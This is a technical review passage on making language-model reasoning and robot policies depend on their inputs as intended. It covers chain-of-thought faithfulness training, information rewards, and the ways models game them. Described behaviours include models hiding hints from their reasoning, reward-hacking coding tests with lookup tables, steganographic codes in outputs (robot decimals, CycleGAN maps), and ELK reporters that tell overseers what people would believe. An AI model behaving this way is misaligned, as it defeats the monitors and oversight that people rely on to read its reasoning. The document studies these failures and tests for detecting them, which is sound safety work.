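Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, use "sufficient" and "necessary" differently. They call reasoning sufficient if it leads to the *correct* answer, so reasoning that fully determines a wrong answer is not sufficient. They call a step necessary if replacing it tends to spoil the result. Their purpose is to shorten reasoning. On grade-school mathematics, dropping unnecessary steps cut the average chain from 114 words to 27 while accuracy rose from 90% to 97%, although the method uses the correct answers to select which steps to drop.

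### Measuring the three properties

To measure completeness and necessity, Jia and colleagues first tried blocking the answer's access to the question or to the reasoning and calculating the KL divergence between the answer's probabilities before and after. They also measured gradients, which show how strongly a small change to each token would affect the loss on the answer. They took the gradient's share on the question's tokens as a sign of a shortcut and its share on the reasoning's tokens as a sign of necessity.

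They checked these measures on two models, using science questions where an added hint had changed the answer. Four other language models judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. Qwen3-8B acknowledged it in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. Qwen scored as more faithful on the sufficiency measure and both gradient measures, but as less faithful on the blocking measure of necessity. This may be due to the problem with duplicate inputs. If the question and its hint already predict the answer, blocking the reasoning changes little even when the model had been using it. The check is also weak, because a meaningless measure would rank two models correctly half the time.

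### Changing what training can reinforce

Jia and colleagues don't add an information term to the loss. They start from a common form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several responses to each prompt, and training reinforces those that earn more than the group's average reward. They leave the responses and rewards alone and change only how the model's weights are updated:

- *Update mask.* During the update, the answer's tokens can't read the question's tokens.
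- *Gradient mask.* The answer can read the question, but the update can't strengthen that connection.
- *CoT gradient.* Only the positions in the reasoning contribute directly to the change in weights.
- *FACT.* The update disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt, so that relying on it directly becomes less reliable.

The first test used arithmetic problems that came with a professor's guess, which was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary training, a small model increasingly followed wrong guesses and seldom mentioned them. All four changes made it mention them much more often. Only CoT gradient also made it substantially more accurate when the guess was wrong.

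In the second test, models repaired faulty programs and earned a reward for passing tests they could see. They learned to write a lookup table of the expected outputs instead of fixing the program. Under every method, the programs passed nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. The reasoning almost never showed the lookup table with ordinary training or the gradient mask. It often did with the other three changes, and CoT gradient gave the most consistent results. This disclosure has limited use because the table is also visible in the submitted program.

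The third test is closer to what a monitor needs. Jia and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics without any hints, then tested it on 1,000 new problems with wrong hints added. Ordinary training and CoT gradient gave similar accuracy without hints, and both models followed wrong hints about equally often. But ordinary training made the model mention the hints less and less, while with CoT gradient the hint appeared in about 90% of the reasoning that led to a hinted answer.

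### CASE: three criteria and their substitutes

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, start from mutual information. With A for the answer in the training data, they want to raise I(C; A) and I(C; A | Q), and to lower I(Q; A | C). Nobody can calculate these quantities for whole passages of text, so the method trains on three kinds of altered example instead:

| Criterion | Altered example | What the loss rewards |
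|---|---|---|
| Raise I(C; A) | The question is missing | Getting the answer from the reasoning alone |
| Raise I(C; A \| Q) | The same question, with reasoning that leads to a different answer | Giving the answer that the reasoning leads to |
| Lower I(Q; A \| C) | The same reasoning, with a false cue in the question | Giving the same answer despite the cue |

On these examples, only the answer tokens count towards the loss, so the model doesn't learn to write the false reasoning. A fourth term trains the model on both the reasoning and the answer in ordinary examples.

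The losses in the first two rows are Barber–Agakov bounds. The method in the second row also raises the maximum I(C; A | Q) that the data allows. In the original data, each question has one answer, so I(C; A | Q) is zero regardless of the reasoning. Pairing each question with two chains that lead to different answers raises the limit to 1 bit, much as swapping instructions does for a robot.

For the third criterion, Wang and colleagues prove an upper bound equal to the average KL divergence between the answer distributions under two questions that could go with the same reasoning. They can't calculate this either, so they train the model to give the same answer under both versions of the question. The false cue matters more here than the bound, because written reasoning usually reveals its question. That makes H(Q | C) close to zero in natural data. I(Q; A | C) can't exceed H(Q | C), so the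 criterion would look satisfied even for a model that ignored its reasoning.

Since all three quantities belong to the data, training changes only the model, which learns to take its answer from the reasoning it receives.

### The mask, and what the scores measure

Once the reasoning is complete, CASE also applies a mask that stops the answer's tokens from attending to the question's tokens. The mask leaves the options visible in multiple-choice tasks. In true/false tasks, it covers only 80% of the question, because otherwise the model might not know which statement to judge.

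Even with the mask, the answer can depend on more than a person can read. The model formed its internal states at each word of the reasoning while the question was in view, and it can still use those states when it answers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also tried deleting the question and having the model answer from the reasoning text alone. On ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions, accuracy fell from 94.4% to 93.8%, while the combined faithfulness score fell from 0.646 to 0.374.

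That score combines four tests. Three measure how much the answer changes when the reasoning is replaced with a row of dots, cut short or altered to support a different conclusion. The fourth replaces the question and counts an unchanged answer as a success. The table gives the combined score for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0 to 1, with the original model's accuracy in brackets.

| Benchmark | Original model | Training only | Mask only | Both |
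|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (92%) | 0.165 | 0.217 | 0.627 | 0.646 |
| ARC-Challenge (86%) | 0.297 | 0.320 | 0.630 | 0.650 |
| StrategyQA (61%) | 0.543 | 0.486 | 0.612 | 0.723 |
| LogiQA (45%) | 0.563 | 0.530 | 0.676 | 0.700 |

Across three models and four benchmarks, CASE scored highest in all 12 settings, on average 37% above the best competing method, with almost the same average accuracy. But the mask alone accounted for most of the gain in 10 settings, and the training losses alone lowered the score in seven.

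The mask also raises the score almost by construction. If the model can't read the question and its reasoning is a row of dots, it can only guess, so its answer will often change. On StrategyQA, whose questions have two possible answers, replacing the reasoning with dots changed 499 of 500 answers from Qwen3-8B under CASE. Guessing would change about half, so many of the new answers were probably invalid. The scores confirm that the mask blocks the direct route, but they are poor evidence that a reader can tell from the reasoning where the answer came from.

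### Rewards that the reasoning can't influence

Another way to make reasoning informative is to reward it directly. In *BOW*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2025) train a model to reason about the next word of a text. They prove that uninformative reasoning can maximize two natural rewards.

The first reward comes from a scorer that reads both the text so far, Q, and the reasoning, C, and reports the log-probability of the true next word, A. The model writes C from Q without seeing A, so C can't add anything about A to someone who has Q:

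P(A | Q, C) = P(A | Q)

A perfect scorer therefore gives the same reward to a careful analysis and to gibberish, and training has no reason to prefer the analysis.

The second reward depends only on whether the model's own answer is right. One part of its gradient improves the answer, given the reasoning. The other part makes a piece of reasoning more probable in proportion to the reward that tends to follow it. If the model already answers from Q alone, the expected reward is the same for any reasoning. The second part then averages to zero, so the answers can keep improving while the reasoning stays arbitrary.

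BOW closes the first route by withholding the text from the scorer, so the reward becomes P(A | C), which gibberish can't raise. Shen and colleagues show that if the scorer is well calibrated and the reward is the logarithm of this probability, the best reasoning minimizes H(A | C), so it retains as much information about the next word as possible. This rewards sufficiency but doesn't ensure that the model's own later answers depend on the reasoning.

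The proof that joint scoring fails assumes a perfect scorer. Reasoning can't add mutual information, but it can make information usable, so a scorer that can't solve the problem by itself will predict better after reading a solution. The bypass is therefore most serious when the next word is easy to predict from the text.

### What withholding the text costs

One training run took about 24 GPU-hours with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward, about 36 with BOW, and 48 with a version of BOW that had an extra regularizer. Shen and colleagues added the regularizer because the reasoning tended to shrink to a few candidate words.

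The reward probably encourages this, because their experiments use the probability of the true word, whereas the proof uses its logarithm. Suppose "Mary works in a hospital. Mary is a" continues with "nurse" 60% of the time and "doctor" 40%. Reasoning that leads the scorer to exactly those probabilities earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 on average, while reasoning that names only "nurse" earns 0.6. A logarithmic reward would favour the reasoning that conveys the true probabilities, since ruling out "doctor" would bring a severe penalty whenever it was the true word.

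The regularizer penalizes differences between the scorer's predictions from the reasoning and its predictions from the text. With the regularizer, human judges rated the reasoning as the most comprehensive 83% of the time, compared with 52% without it (ties were allowed). But the reasoning gave the next-word description the judges expected only 41% of the time, compared with 81% without the regularizer.

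The benefits are clearest on ambiguous text. On a test of unclear references, Qwen2.5-7B scored 36% before training, 51% after BOW and 79% with the regularizer. A baseline whose scorer also saw the text scored 15%. The differences were much smaller on ten general reasoning benchmarks, where the average was 69.7% before training, 69.7% after BOW, 70.8% with the regularizer and 69.6% for the baseline.

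The model can also restore the withheld text by copying it into the reasoning. BOW instructs the model to restate whatever the scorer needs, and a complete copy would let the scorer predict the next word without any analysis.

### Easy tasks and hard tasks

Without special training, whether a model uses its written reasoning seems to depend on the task. Jia and Mu took chains of reasoning that had led to correct answers, altered one step, cut off everything after it and let the model continue. Sometimes the model continued as if the step had not been altered, and sometimes it openly corrected the step. The table shows how often it instead followed the error to a wrong answer.

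| Model | Grade-school mathematics | Knowledge questions | Hard reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

For Gemma and Llama, the written reasoning has almost no effect on answers to the easiest tasks but affects many answers to the hardest. This pattern is much weaker for DeepSeek, which is specialized for reasoning and corrects or ignores most errors. CASE's table is consistent with the results for Gemma and Llama, since the original Llama's score was lowest on the benchmarks where it was most accurate.

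Jia and Mu overstate the role of difficulty when they attribute to it 98.8% of the variation that their statistical model explains, and only 0.8% to the kind of alteration. They treated multistep arithmetic as a separate difficulty level, above all the others. Changing a number there misled Gemma 64.5% of the time, but altering the text misled it only 18.6% of the time, less often than on the knowledge questions. Human annotators also found that the software had misread many correct answers on the hard reasoning tasks as errors. In a random sample, they put the error rate on those tasks at 24% instead of 44%, still above the 15% for knowledge questions and zero for grade-school mathematics.

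The best evidence comes from comparing subjects within the knowledge questions, which share one format. Gemma followed the error 7.5% of the time in high-school psychology and 53.7% of the time in global facts. But recalling a fact takes little reasoning, so part of this effect may be that a model follows the text when it has low confidence in its own answer.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves that some tasks can't be solved without the content of the reasoning. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of steps before it produces each token. Longer calculations have to go through tokens that it writes and then reads back. The *ceiling* of a task is the best accuracy that any calculation with a fixed number of steps can reach. Replacing the reasoning with filler or a copy of the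 question leaves only a fixed number of steps between question and answer, so accuracy can't exceed the ceiling, however the model was trained.

In their test case, a model must work out which of 60 orientations an object ends up in after a series of rotations. For long series, the ceiling is 1.7%, the accuracy of guessing. Small transformers that wrote down every intermediate orientation solved series of up to 128 rotations perfectly. When He and colleagues replaced that reasoning, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%. The theorem is less informative about short problems. A model with eight layers and no written reasoning still solved 88.6% of 64-rotation series.

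No one knows the ceiling for ordinary mathematics problems, but the same experiment suggests it is well below 100%. Erasing the reasoning of four public models lowered their accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of such problems, by 52 to 60 points. Shuffling the sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points, presumably because the model could still find the sentence that stated the answer. Reasoning can therefore be necessary for finding an answer even when the final step only copies it. The theorem doesn't require the reasoning to be readable either.

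### What a regularizer adds in each case

On an easy task, ordinary training gives the model little reason to use its reasoning, so any dependence has to come from a regularizer or a mask. But these can make the answer depend on the text without making the model work the problem out there. The model can solve the problem in its first few words of reasoning, write the answer down and then read it back. The text helps a monitor only if it also reveals what influenced that answer, as it did when CoT gradient made a model mention the hints.

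On a hard task, a network's limits already make the written reasoning necessary, and rewarding a model for depending on it may do harm. CASE's counterfactual examples train a model to give a wrong answer when the reasoning supports one. By the same standard, DeepSeek's tendency to recover from altered steps would count against it, although most users would want a model to notice mistakes in its own work.

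Completeness is still worth enforcing on hard tasks, because a hint can make a hard question easy. The arithmetic may take many written steps, but copying the professor's guess takes one. In Jia and colleagues' test, copying was right 75% of the time, so the ceiling for that task was at least 75%. The necessity theorem allows a model to reach that accuracy without using its reasoning.

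## How a model can satisfy the regularizer without using the input as intended

An output can depend completely on the designated input without using it in any way that helps with the task. A reward for mutual information can't rule this out, because of a basic property of the quantity itself. The argument has five steps:

1. Re-encoding a variable reversibly leaves its mutual information with every other variable unchanged. If someone writes "black" for 0 and "white" for 1, a reader learns exactly as much from the colour as from the number.
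2. Mutual information therefore depends on how well an observer can infer the input from the output, and not on what the output does.
3. Most outputs have details that don't affect the task, such as the last decimals of a motor command or the choice between two synonyms.
4. A model can copy the designated input into one of these details. The output's conditional information about the input then equals H(D | O), the maximum that the data allow, and the task loss hardly changes.
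5. At its maximum, the reward has no gradient. Only the task loss still trains the model, and the task loss is what allowed the model to ignore the input.

The argument proves only that such a solution exists. Whether training finds it depends on whether copying the input is easier to learn than using it as intended.

### A robot that hides its instructions

Suppose a designer rewards a robot policy for mutual information between its motor commands and its instructions, and computes the reward on movements the policy generates. In each scene, the policy receives one of 16 instructions at random, so the instruction carries 4 bits. Most pairs of scene and instruction have no demonstrations, so the reward is the only training signal for them.

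Each command is an angle in degrees, and digits after the second decimal place don't affect the motor. The policy chooses the angle from the scene alone and then writes the instruction's number in the fourth and fifth decimal places. It outputs 30.00007 for instruction 7 and 30.00012 for instruction 12, and the arm moves the same way both times.

| Policy | Information in the command about the instruction, given the scene | Information in the movement about the instruction, given the scene | Instructions carried out |
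|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every instruction | 4 bits | 4 bits | 100% |
| Follows 90%, otherwise does one of the other 15 tasks at random | 3.14 bits | 3.14 bits | 90% |
| Follows the scene and hides the number | 4 bits | 0 bits | 6% |

The useless policy earns a higher reward than the one that follows nine in ten instructions. If the experimenter looks only at the command, the useless policy still meets the causal definition of use, because changing the instruction changes the command.

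Something similar happens in *skill discovery*, where a simulated robot learns without a task. The robot receives a random code and earns a reward when a second network can recover the code from the robot's state. The aim is for each code to produce a different behaviour. *Lipschitz-constrained Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2022) showed that a four-legged robot called Ant learned a different pose for each code without walking. The second network could recover the code from the joint angles, so walking would have added nothing to the reward. This case differs from the hidden decimals because Ant's poses were visible and walking was never a stated requirement, but it is good evidence that training settles on whatever distinguishable behaviour is easiest to learn.

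### Hidden signals in translated images

CycleGAN, an image translator, is a closer parallel to the hidden decimals. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. One network turns a photograph into a map, and a second turns the map back into a photograph. The loss penalizes differences between the original and rebuilt photographs, as well as maps that don't look real. Up to constants, the first penalty is a Barber–Agakov bound on the information between photograph and map, so it works like a reward for recovering the instruction from the robot's command.

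The rebuilt photographs showed details that weren't visible in the map, such as a pattern of black dots on a white roof where the map looked plain grey. The first network had stored these details in variations too faint for people to see. Adding random noise to the map with a standard deviation of about 3 of the 256 brightness levels damaged the rebuilt photographs nearly as much as stronger noise did. Saving the map as a JPEG also destroyed them. Noise that varied smoothly across the map did little harm, so most of the stored information was in the fine detail.

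An ordinary map leaves out roof colours and individual trees, so CycleGAN could rebuild the photograph only by hiding such details in the map. But the robot's visible movement can carry all 4 bits of its instruction, so a reward for information is less likely to make it hide anything.

The second network also learned to read increasingly faint signals. Chu and colleagues found that they could make it produce any photograph they chose by adding a small perturbation to almost any map, and that the perturbation needed became smaller as training continued. A critic trained alongside a model can similarly learn whatever code the model uses.

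### When more information makes a worse representation

In *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) tested whether representations with more mutual information are more useful. They cut pictures of handwritten digits in half and trained two encoders so that the representations of the top and bottom halves would share as much information as possible. They then trained a linear classifier to recognize the digit from the top half's representation. A linear classifier given the raw pixels of the top half is right about 85% of the time.

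In one experiment the encoders were reversible by design, so the true mutual information stayed constant throughout training, but both its estimate and the classifier's accuracy rose. The researchers then trained a reversible encoder of the same design to make the classifier fail. The classifier's accuracy dropped well below its accuracy on raw pixels, although this encoder also had the maximum mutual information. They point out that saving each picture as a PNG file would probably have the same effect, since the file keeps all the information in a form that a linear classifier can hardly use.

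More flexible critics, which can give tighter bounds on mutual information, led to representations barely better than raw pixels, while simple critics did clearly better. When two kinds of encoder reached the same mutual information estimate, the one designed for images gave much higher accuracy. Tschannen and colleagues conclude that such methods may succeed more because of network design than because of mutual information.

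This both supports and weakens the re-encoding argument. A simple critic detects only information it can decode, so it measures something closer to usable information, which re-encoding does change. In practice, a regularizer may therefore not reward some hidden codes, because its critic is too weak to find them. That protection is unreliable for the robot because neural networks easily distinguish small numerical differences, as *Language Guided Skill Discovery* (2024) points out.

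### The right input for the wrong purpose

A policy can also respond visibly and sensibly to its instruction and still use it wrongly, by moving to the place where the named object stood during training instead of finding it in the picture. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* tested six robot policies for this by recording where the gripper first closed. In one test the scene was familiar but the instruction named a different object in it:

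| Policy | Closed where the scene's usual task takes place | Closed at the named object's place in training | Closed on the named object |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| TurboVLA | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| SmolVLA | 83.5% | 15% | 0% |
| π0-FAST | 1.5% | 95.5% | 0% |
| π0 | 0% | 98.5% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 18% | 78.5% | 1% |

Given the scene, OpenVLA-OFT's destination carries no information about the instruction, while π0's carries nearly the maximum. But neither model ever closed its gripper on the object it was told to pick up.

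A second test kept the instruction the same but swapped the positions of the named object and another object. Five of the policies went to the named object's old position in 796 of 800 trials and never closed on the object at its new position. π0.5 closed on it there in 42 of 200 trials.

The researchers then blocked connections inside π0.5 to find out why. The part that generates movements can read the instruction directly, or indirectly through picture positions that have already taken in the instruction. Excluding grasps that a memorized location could explain, π0.5 succeeded in 29 of 200 trials. Blocking the route through the picture reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64. π0.5 therefore has some ability to find the moved object, but the direct route usually overrides it. With every object in its usual place, π0.5 still succeeded in 199 of 200 grasps when the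 direct route was blocked. Both routes lead to the same spot in the training scenes, so ordinary training does little to favor either.

A different term, the mutual information between the movement and the object's position given the instruction, could in principle distinguish these policies. It is zero for a policy that goes to memorized places. But if each object always stands in the same place in the training data, it is zero for every policy, so the designer again needs more varied data.

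A method from *When Vision Overrides Language* strengthens the instruction's whole effect, which can make the policy worse at grasping the named object. When a can of alphabet soup had swapped places with the butter, the method cut successful grasps from 21 to 5 in 50 trials, and the gripper mostly closed on the butter. Amplifying only the instruction's route through the picture and suppressing its direct route raised the rate of reaching moved objects from 22.0% to 52.6% across ten tasks. It did not help with the barbecue sauce, whose name barely drew the policy's attention to the right bottle.

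### A reporter that describes what people would believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a thought experiment in which dependence on the right input isn't enough, even in principle. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One network, the *predictor*, predicts what the vault's camera will show. A second, the *reporter*, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can supply training answers only for cases they can judge themselves.

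Two different reporters fit all those answers. The *direct translator* puts into words what the predictor has inferred about the diamond. The *human simulator* infers from the predicted video what a person watching it would believe. Their answers differ when a thief has tampered with the camera so well that nobody could notice.

The predictor's state is the designated input here, and both reporters depend on it, since the simulator gets the video from there. A reward for information between the answers and the state therefore gives no general reason to prefer the translator. Christiano and colleagues consider five other penalties, none of which measures mutual information, and find a counterexample to each:

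| What the penalty discourages | Why it might favour the translator | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning | With a large enough predictor, translation is more complex |
| Computation | The simulator has to reason, while the translator looks the answer up | Looking things up in a huge predictor can take longer than human-style reasoning |
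| Relying on results that the predictor computes late | The predictor works out the theft before it works out the video | The predictor may settle what people will believe before it settles what happens |
| Working with many different predictors | The simulator needs only the video, which any predictor supplies | A simulator can recognize its own predictor and answer nonsense with any other |
| Inconsistent answers to similar cases | The simulator reports tampering only when people could see it | A simulator can learn to look consistent |

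A follow-up, Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, reviews 197 proposals from the center's contest for new methods. One group of proposals is close to a conditional information reward, favouring reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's state even when the video stays the same. Suppose a thief has taken the diamond in half of the cases where the video shows it. Given the video, the translator's answers then have 1 bit of information about the state, and the simulator's have none.

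This reward separates the original two reporters, but it fails against a third. Where a person couldn't be sure of the answer, the new reporter picks "yes" or "no" according to some irrelevant number in the predictor's state. These answers also contain 1 bit of information about the state, but none about the diamond. Checking against the training answers can't detect this reporter, because they cover only cases that people are sure about.

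Other entrants proposed rewarding answers that help another network reconstruct the predictor's state. A reporter could then encode information in its choice of words. Restricting it to short answers would prevent this, but it could still encode information in claims that nobody can check, such as claims about events on the far side of the moon. The Alignment Research Center thinks this second code requires a substantial extra assumption about the world, and it awarded prizes to proposals that only this code could break. All these counterexamples show that a method could fail, without showing that failure is likely. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that some method works even in the worst case.

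Researchers at Anthropic have since built a system similar to this last group of proposals. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe another model's internal state in words and a third to rebuild the state from the description. The reward depends on the rebuilt state, so it doesn't require the description to be readable. In some early runs, the descriptions degenerated into gibberish while the reconstructions improved.

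Training both models on ordinary summaries first, then penalizing departures from that style, largely prevented this. The researchers then looked for hidden codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse, and this drop in quality didn't grow during training, so most of the information was in the meaning of the text. The researchers still expect that enough further training would produce a code.

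Informative descriptions still made false claims about the text the model had read, at a substantial rate that stayed about the same throughout training. Deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but false claims on the right subject helped more than unrelated ones. For example, a description that names the wrong Korean king still conveys that the text is about Korean history. Training for reconstruction rewards this, even though the description would mislead a trusting reader about the king.

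### Which tests catch which failures

Designers can check in several ways whether a model satisfies the regularizer by using the input as intended. The table matches these checks to the failures above and to those that particular regularizers allow.

| What the model does | A test that catches it | A test that misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the instruction into the last decimals of a command | Rounding the command | Training a new critic on the commands |
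| Goes to a memorized place for each object | Moving the object | Checking that a new instruction changes the movement |
| Worsens the baseline that the reward subtracts | Training a new baseline | Rounding the output |
| Passes a finished answer through a narrow bottleneck | Testing on new objects | Counting the bits in the bottleneck |
| Hides an attribute from one adversary | Training a new critic | Measuring that adversary's accuracy |
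| Gives the same output for every input | Changing the input | Training a new critic to look for a shortcut |
| Writes empty reasoning for a scorer that can do without it | Replacing the reasoning | Checking the final answers |
| Reports what people would believe | None of these reliably | Checking that the answers depend on the predictor's state |

The most direct remedy is to score only the behaviour that matters, such as the arm's path instead of the raw command. Someone has to decide what matters, though, and research on skill discovery shows how hard that is. Measuring only Ant's position on the ground made it walk, but ruled out every skill that doesn't involve moving around. Park and colleagues instead replaced the information reward with

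(φ(end state) − φ(start state)) · z

where z is the code and φ is a trained summary of the robot's state. They required that φ never change by more than the state itself does, so a large reward takes a large movement. This made Ant travel, but *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2023) objects that such a distance treats every dimension of the state as equally important. A method that *Focused Skill Discovery* (2025) describes rewards information about chosen variables and penalizes it in the others, so it also needs a list of variables. Even a well-chosen score leaves some freedom. If only the object in the gripper counts, a policy can earn all 4 bits by picking up a different wrong object for each instruction.

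Limiting precision works well against a code in a single number and badly against one spread over many. If noise is ten times as strong as a hidden signal, each number can carry at most

½ log₂(1 + 0.1²) = 0.0072 bits

At that strength, sending four bits takes at least 560 numbers, which a robot with seven motor commands per step produces in 80 steps. A colour picture of 256 × 256 pixels can carry up to 1,400 bits at the same strength. The noise that ruined CycleGAN's reconstructions was added after training, and a model trained with the noise could learn a code that better withstands it.

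Training a new critic shows whether information is present, which a designer needs to know when trying to remove it. This does not guard against a hidden copy, because the new critic would find the same 4 bits in the robot's decimals. A critic trained only on human demonstrations would work better, since its training data does not contain the code. Using that critic as a test is safer than using it as a reward, because a policy trained against a fixed network may find slight disturbances that cause errors in the network's output.

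Interventions are only as informative as the outcome the experimenter records. A new instruction changes both one policy's hidden decimals and where π0 reaches, so both policies pass if any change counts. Interventions inside the network reveal more, as blocking connections in π0.5 did, but they become less trustworthy once they are part of training. For example, the Alignment Research Center describes a reporter that checks one part of the predictor's state for signs of tampering and gives the answers the test requires when it finds them.

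Data in which the inputs conflict expose both the hidden decimals and the memorized places, if the experimenter records whether the robot did the right thing. One kind of conflict may not be enough to explain a failure. When the object was moved, both π0 and OpenVLA-OFT went to its old place. Only a second test, which named a different object, showed that π0 was following the instruction while OpenVLA-OFT was following the scene. Someone must also know the right answer to run such tests. In the vault example, experimenters could stage a theft and check the reporter's answers, but this would cover only the tricks that people can think of.
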